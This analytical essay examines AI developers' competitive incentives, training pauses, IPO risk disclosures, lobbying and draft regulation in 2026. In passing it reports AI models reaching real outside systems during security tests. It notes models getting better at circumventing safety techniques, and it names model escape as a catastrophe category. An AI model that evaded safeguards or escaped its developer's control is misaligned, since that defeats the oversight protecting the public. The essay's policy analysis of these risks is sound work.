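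OpenAI received two warnings from its own staff and treated them differently. Few outsiders knew of any problem when the first arrived, but by the second, lawmakers and journalists were watching and the company had already seen the consequences of a failure. Manville followed the same pattern when it labelled its fiberglass soon after going bankrupt over asbestos. OpenAI may have learned to take such warnings more seriously, or it may simply have had more to lose by ignoring the second.

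The pauses may also have cost less than they seem to. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing capacity, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Chips that are not training a new model can serve paying customers, though OpenAI did not give this as a reason for pausing.

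Making safety evidence a condition of training would be a more lasting change. On the day of the Astra delay, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Like an assurance bond, this would put the burden of proof on the developer. But OpenAI describes a full safety case as an aspiration, and a company that writes and judges its own case can lower the standard when a deadline approaches.

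After Anthropic's models had reached real outside systems during security tests, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the settings of some training environments and suspended non-essential training, according to 北京商报. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for a recent model in order to improve security. Without a date or a duration for the delay, outsiders cannot tell whether it came before the incidents or how much it cost.

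Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules under which it develops more dangerous models, once included a pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. The company revised the policy in February 2026. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic walked back the pledge and said it did so because the regulatory climate had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution. Le Menestrel had hoped in 2013 that companies would decide in advance what they would give up for safety. Anthropic made such a commitment but retreated from it when the regulatory climate changed.

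### "Pacing the Frontier" and the cost of slowing alone

AI developers now acknowledge that they face competitive pressure. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people soon signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warned that AI which automates AI research could advance faster than anyone can understand or control. According to the text reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they also wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for a joint slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

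OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*.

An invented example shows when a company loses by slowing down alone. Two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. If both race, each earns $10 billion, and if both slow down, each earns $8 billion. If only one slows down, it earns $2 billion and its rival earns $15 billion. Each company that races adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would hurt both companies equally, whoever caused it. The table shows one company's expected result, in billions of dollars, for different amounts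 it could lose in a disaster.

| This company | Its rival | Would lose nothing | Would lose 40 | Would lose 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 10 | 2 | −10 |
| Races | Slows | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| Slows | Races | 2 | −2 | −8 |
| Slows | Slows | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When both companies race, for instance, the chance of disaster is 20%, so a company that would lose 40 in a disaster expects a payoff of 10 − 0.20 × 40 = 2.

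If outsiders would bear all the harm, a company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It also has no interest in a joint slowdown, since it earns 10 when both race and 8 when both slow.

If the loss is 40, each company gets 8 when both slow down and 2 when both race. Yet each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down is not enough to solve it, because either company could gain 3 by secretly breaking the promise. Anthropic made the same point in June 2026 when it called for a way to pause together, arguing that rivals would have to be able to verify each other's restraint and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

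Racing earns a company an extra 7 or 8, depending on what its rival does, but raises its expected loss by a tenth of what it would lose in a disaster. If it would lose 100, slowing is the better choice even if the rival races. Between 70 and 80, each company does best by copying the other, and below 70, racing is better. Caution is therefore profitable for a company that bears a large enough share of the harm. A company's limited assets weaken this incentive because they cap what it can lose, as in the assurance bond example.

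Executives who fear human extinction expect to share fully in the harm. In the example, this seems to give them reason to slow down, but only because the example assumes that one company's restraint makes disaster less likely. If a single racing company is enough to bring the chance of disaster to 20%, a company that slows down alone gives up 8 without reducing the risk, however large the harm would be. Coxon and Marks describe reasoning close to this at Anthropic. A company that considers itself the most careful may even expect its own withdrawal to raise the risk.

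The statement's signatories seem to see themselves in the middle column, where companies want a joint slowdown but cannot trust one another to keep to it. Some critics instead see talk of extreme risk as mainly a lobbying strategy. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of pausing voluntarily alongside rival companies. Competition law may hinder such a pause. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from working together on safety even when the benefit is clear.

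The example exaggerates competitive pressure by assuming that a company must either stop completely or not slow down at all. OpenAI twice paused alone while it continued to sell ChatGPT. Competition makes a long halt very expensive, but a company can still improve its monitoring or delay for a few weeks, which is roughly what the two OpenAI employees were asking for.

### Stock market listings

Selling shares to the public gives a company new reasons to grow, but also requires it to describe its dangers. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq in November. Risks take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

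Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that it might become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a further warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, no AI developer could buy a guarantee for an assurance bond large enough to cover the worst case.

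Ortutay reports another passage from the prospectus, in which Anthropic said its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. It listed the consequences as safety incidents, regulation, a damaged reputation and harm to its business. This resembles the ordinary business reasoning Le Menestrel and Rode describe. But companies use a prospectus to warn investors how they might lose money, so the wording is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers care about.

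In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will adopt most of the pacing measures only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. He puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which he did not consider good growth. With these commitments and expectations, Anthropic would lose heavily from a long delay, but it had about $131 billion on hand, so it could afford a short one.

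Shareholders will have limited power to push for speed. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of shares. But the founders' personal wealth depends on the company's growth, because they own part of it. It was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading. Former employees and others familiar with Anthropic said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 staff. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision and wanted companies to compete on safety.

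OpenAI is also preparing to go public, reportedly at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, though the listing may not come until 2027. The planned listing makes its pauses harder to interpret. A pause delays products that investors want to see, but another attack like the one on Hugging Face shortly before the listing could cost OpenAI far more.

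## How AI companies influence research and regulation

AI developers take political actions as well as business ones, trying to influence regulation, research and public opinion. A major difference from the lead and asbestos industries is that several AI chief executives say publicly that their product could cause a catastrophe.

### Counting influence

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of these tactics. The team listed 27 ways an industry can bend regulation to its own interest, drawing on research into tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals and on ten months of weekly expert discussions. Two researchers then separately read each of 100 news articles and marked the tactics it reported. Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters and appeared around four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain,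 South Korea and France. The other 25 came from stories researchers had shared in a private forum.

They found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and "elusion of law", meaning breaches or strained readings of competition, privacy, copyright and labour law. About half the articles also contained an argument justifying the industry's influence. "Regulation stifles innovation" appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15.

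Some of this falls outside Le Menestrel and Rode's idea of political action. A company that ignores copyright law is making a decision about its own product. A minister repeating an industry argument also counts as an instance, though a minister is not a company. Choosing the labels also required a lot of judgement. On first reading, the two researchers chose exactly the same tactics for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any label they could not agree on.

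The choice of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, because the researchers had collected the forum articles as examples of industry influence. News coverage can therefore show that a tactic occurs, but not how often, since reporters write about what is new and most lobbying is routine. It also cannot show a tactic's effect, because readers cannot tell from a report of a private meeting how the law would have differed without that meeting. Birhane and colleagues accept both limits but still want policymakers to treat the industry's influence as an emergency.

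In *Generative Influence*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched US federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. The number of lobbyists working on these subjects rose from 1,332 in 2022, or 11% of all federal lobbyists, to 3,570 in 2025, or 26%. Because many lobbyists work for several clients, the researchers also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, the client was a corporation or a corporate trade group in 82%. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists, Microsoft 63, Meta 55 and Google 45.

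These figures overstate the effort in one way, because they count a lobbyist who mentioned AI once the same as one who worked on nothing else. They also include companies with no AI models to defend, such as Walmart and Netflix. The forms list subjects but not positions, so the figures include lobbyists for stricter rules as well as opponents. Tanglis and O’Grady conclude that the surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but a count of lobbyists cannot show that Congress would otherwise have acted.

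The AI industry's election spending is divided over regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group backing candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Leading the Future, which supports lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million that year. Most of the money available to these two groups was therefore on the side of fewer rules.

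### Influence over research

The lead industry controlled the evidence on its additive for 40 years by paying for all the studies. Two papers from 2025 argue that technology companies have similar power over research on their own products.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe how a company can influence research without fraud, for example by burying unwelcome results, funding sympathetic academics or restricting access to data. Their best example is Meta's use of different statistical standards for benefits and harms. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted a result as significant if its p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance alone, was below 0.1. Meta and academic researchers used a stricter standard when they studied possible harm to the 2020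 US election. They found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. After they corrected for the number of effects tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the threshold Meta used for benefits. The correction is good practice, so the fault lies in applying it only to harms.

They also tried to measure undisclosed funding. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people the company has funded, but a database search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. This suggests that some researchers don't disclose the funding, though comparing a number of people with a number of papers cannot show how many.

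Nearly all of this evidence is about social media. For AI, the paper relies mainly on the case of Timnit Gebru, who by its account lost her job at Google after refusing to retract work on the problems of large language models. The rest of its argument about AI is an inference from the tobacco, asbestos and oil industries.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines a 2024 article that urged governments to demand strong evidence before adopting far-reaching AI rules. It found that five of the article's 17 authors had industry ties that the article did not list. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The article later gained a note saying that some affiliations were missing, but the note did not name them. *Pitfalls* also reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a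 leading AI conference, in 2023.

These facts show that the industry is involved in AI research and that some of its ties were hidden. Casper and colleagues go further and compare calls for more evidence with the "Deny and Delay Playbook" of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. Researchers who compared tobacco industry-funded studies with independent ones found that the funded scientists were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Neither of the 2025 papers makes that comparison for AI safety research, so the analogy is only a reason for suspicion.

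Their response to arguments for delay does not depend on the analogy. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from rules that require them to register models, document risks or report incidents. Scientific uncertainty may be a reason to postpone limits, but it strengthens the case for reporting rules, because these produce the missing evidence. By February 2025, the United States had fully adopted one of 15 such measures, a government AI institute.

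*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found less industry influence than this argument would suggest. The study analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. However, public comments are only one channel of influence, and companies with lobbyists may not need to cite research in them.

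### Warnings of catastrophe

Tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and chose a strategy of calling for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives have found a better one. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, he says they talk about the end of civilisation to draw attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other existing harms. The warnings also suggest that only the companies understand the technology well enough to control it.

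His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning of extinction, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. She later pushed to weaken the AI Act. This sequence fits his theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that she took the warnings seriously and yielded to ordinary pressure over competitiveness.

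The news survey gives his theory little support. Birhane and colleagues identified 11 recurring arguments used to justify industry influence, and future catastrophe was not one of them. This isn't conclusive, because the researchers may not have counted a warning as a justification. But the arguments they found, about red tape and competitiveness, could have come from almost any industry. Some opponents of AI regulation use the tobacco argument against warnings of catastrophic risk. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that the discussion of AI's added risks still relied on research questions and hypotheticals, and that new rules should wait.

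AI companies argue that the danger is real and that competition prevents any one of them from dealing with it alone, as their staff did in "Pacing the Frontier". In its defence, Anthropic can cite its support for SB 53, a California law on the most powerful models, which it endorsed while saying it would prefer federal rules (Anthropic, 2025). It later broke with other technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. In December 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, again asked Congress to regulate AI, though Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

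A sincere warning can still divert attention, so Kayser-Bril could be right about that effect even if he is wrong about the motive. To judge the motive, an observer needs evidence that would look different if the executives did not mean what they said. A warning that sincere and cynical companies would both issue doesn't help distinguish them. Suppose the observer initially thinks sincerity and cynicism are equally likely, and that 60% of sincere companies but only 20% of cynical ones would back a law that costs them money. Seeing a company back such a law then raises the chance that it is sincere from 50% to 75%. The percentages are invented, but they show why backing such a law is better evidence of sincerity than a speech. What a company asks for in private is also useful evidence, because it has less reason to perform.

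### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could have suspended a model.

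Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made three main objections:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, with no standards or licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.
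- The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
- The draft would override state laws such as SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Commerce could never set stricter standards, so any improvement would need a new act of Congress.

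Parts of Anthropic's draft were less unusual than the reaction implied. The FRONTIER Act would also have overridden SB 53. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion match California law, and an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act used them too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. But in both of those, the figures defined the risks that a company's safety plan had to cover. Anthropic used them as a minimum for government intervention, which is a much greater restriction. Hashim, however, thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. The draft also left child-safety and civil-rights laws alone, so Anthropic was not using catastrophic risk to remove protections against those present harms.

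Anthropic first defended its draft bill as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After several days of criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He described the draft as a translation of Anthropic's published proposals for a few congressional offices, and said it did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for.

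In December Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reports that he now wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed. He also promised to support mandatory testing, giving evaluators the same access as employees, waiting periods to slow AI that improves itself, and powers to delay or block dangerous models.

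If Amodei had not read the draft, it is weak evidence about his sincerity. It is better evidence about Anthropic as an organisation, because the company's policy staff asked for weaker powers over it than its chief executive was calling for in public. Le Menestrel and Rode's explanation requires only people who find it natural to protect the firm, not a cynical leader. Amodei took his stronger position after the leak, so it cannot show what Anthropic would have accepted if the draft had stayed private.

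### The government as customer and regulator

Anthropic also had a reason to fear officials with wide powers. It had asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

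This dispute reverses the usual pattern in the European Environment Agency's histories, where companies resisted precautions that officials were slow to demand. Anthropic wanted limits, and the Pentagon opposed them. The Pentagon was acting as a customer, and a government that buys AI for its armed forces has an interest in fewer restrictions, even while its other departments write safety rules. The dispute also gives other developers a commercial reason not to set limits. It makes Anthropic's preference for a court over an agency easier to understand, although having a court decide would protect a reckless company just as well.

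By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major plans for regulating the most capable models, but none had become law. All three would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Commerce has a practical advantage because it already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that a House draft in June would have given the centre a formal legal basis and $100 million a year to write voluntary standards. But the department also exists to promote American business. The British agriculture ministry had a similar conflict of duties over mad cow disease. A regulator inside Commerce may hesitate to block a product that the rest of the department is trying to sell abroad.

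State laws offer some protection if that happens, so it matters a great deal whether federal law overrides them. In July, Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Obernolte and Trahan proposal was the best federal framework yet, but that it would do more harm than good because it would override state AI laws. None of the three December proposals, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws.

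### Liability, bonds and disclosure

Le Menestrel and Rode's economic remedies have made less progress. One of the three proposals, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. States are also considering liability, but AI companies disagree about what the rules should be. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills on liability for AI catastrophes, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026).

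The SAFE AI Act would be a good test of Amodei's promises. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, both close to measures he says he supports. The draft also includes liability, which he did not list, so if Anthropic supports all of it, the company will be accepting a burden it has not already offered to bear.

None of the three proposals centres on an assurance bond or compulsory insurance. The main difficulty is that a bond large enough to cover the worst case might be impossible to insure. A bond of $1 billion, the damage threshold in Anthropic's draft, would be affordable but weak, because it would take less than 1% of the money the company has on hand. If the company had a 5% chance of losing the bond, the expected cost would be $50 million, which is trivial beside its quarterly revenue. With a $50 billion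 bond and the same chance of loss, the expected cost would be $2.5 billion, enough to justify a good deal of extra testing. The larger bond still wouldn't cover the worst outcomes, but lawmakers could require it without first working out how to insure against extinction.

Disclosure is the remedy closest to existing in practice. US law already requires lobbyists to report their clients and subjects, which is how Tanglis and O'Grady could count them. But much is left out of these reports. For example, data-centre companies also seek influence through consultations on electricity markets, which do not appear in lobbying records. Governments can be secretive too. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, more than two dozen advocates have asked the White House to be more open about its voluntary AI safety framework. The public could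 have learned from Anthropic's filings that it was lobbying on AI, but learned what wording it wanted only through a leak. Requiring companies to publish any draft law they give to legislators would have made the text public weeks earlier, at almost no cost.
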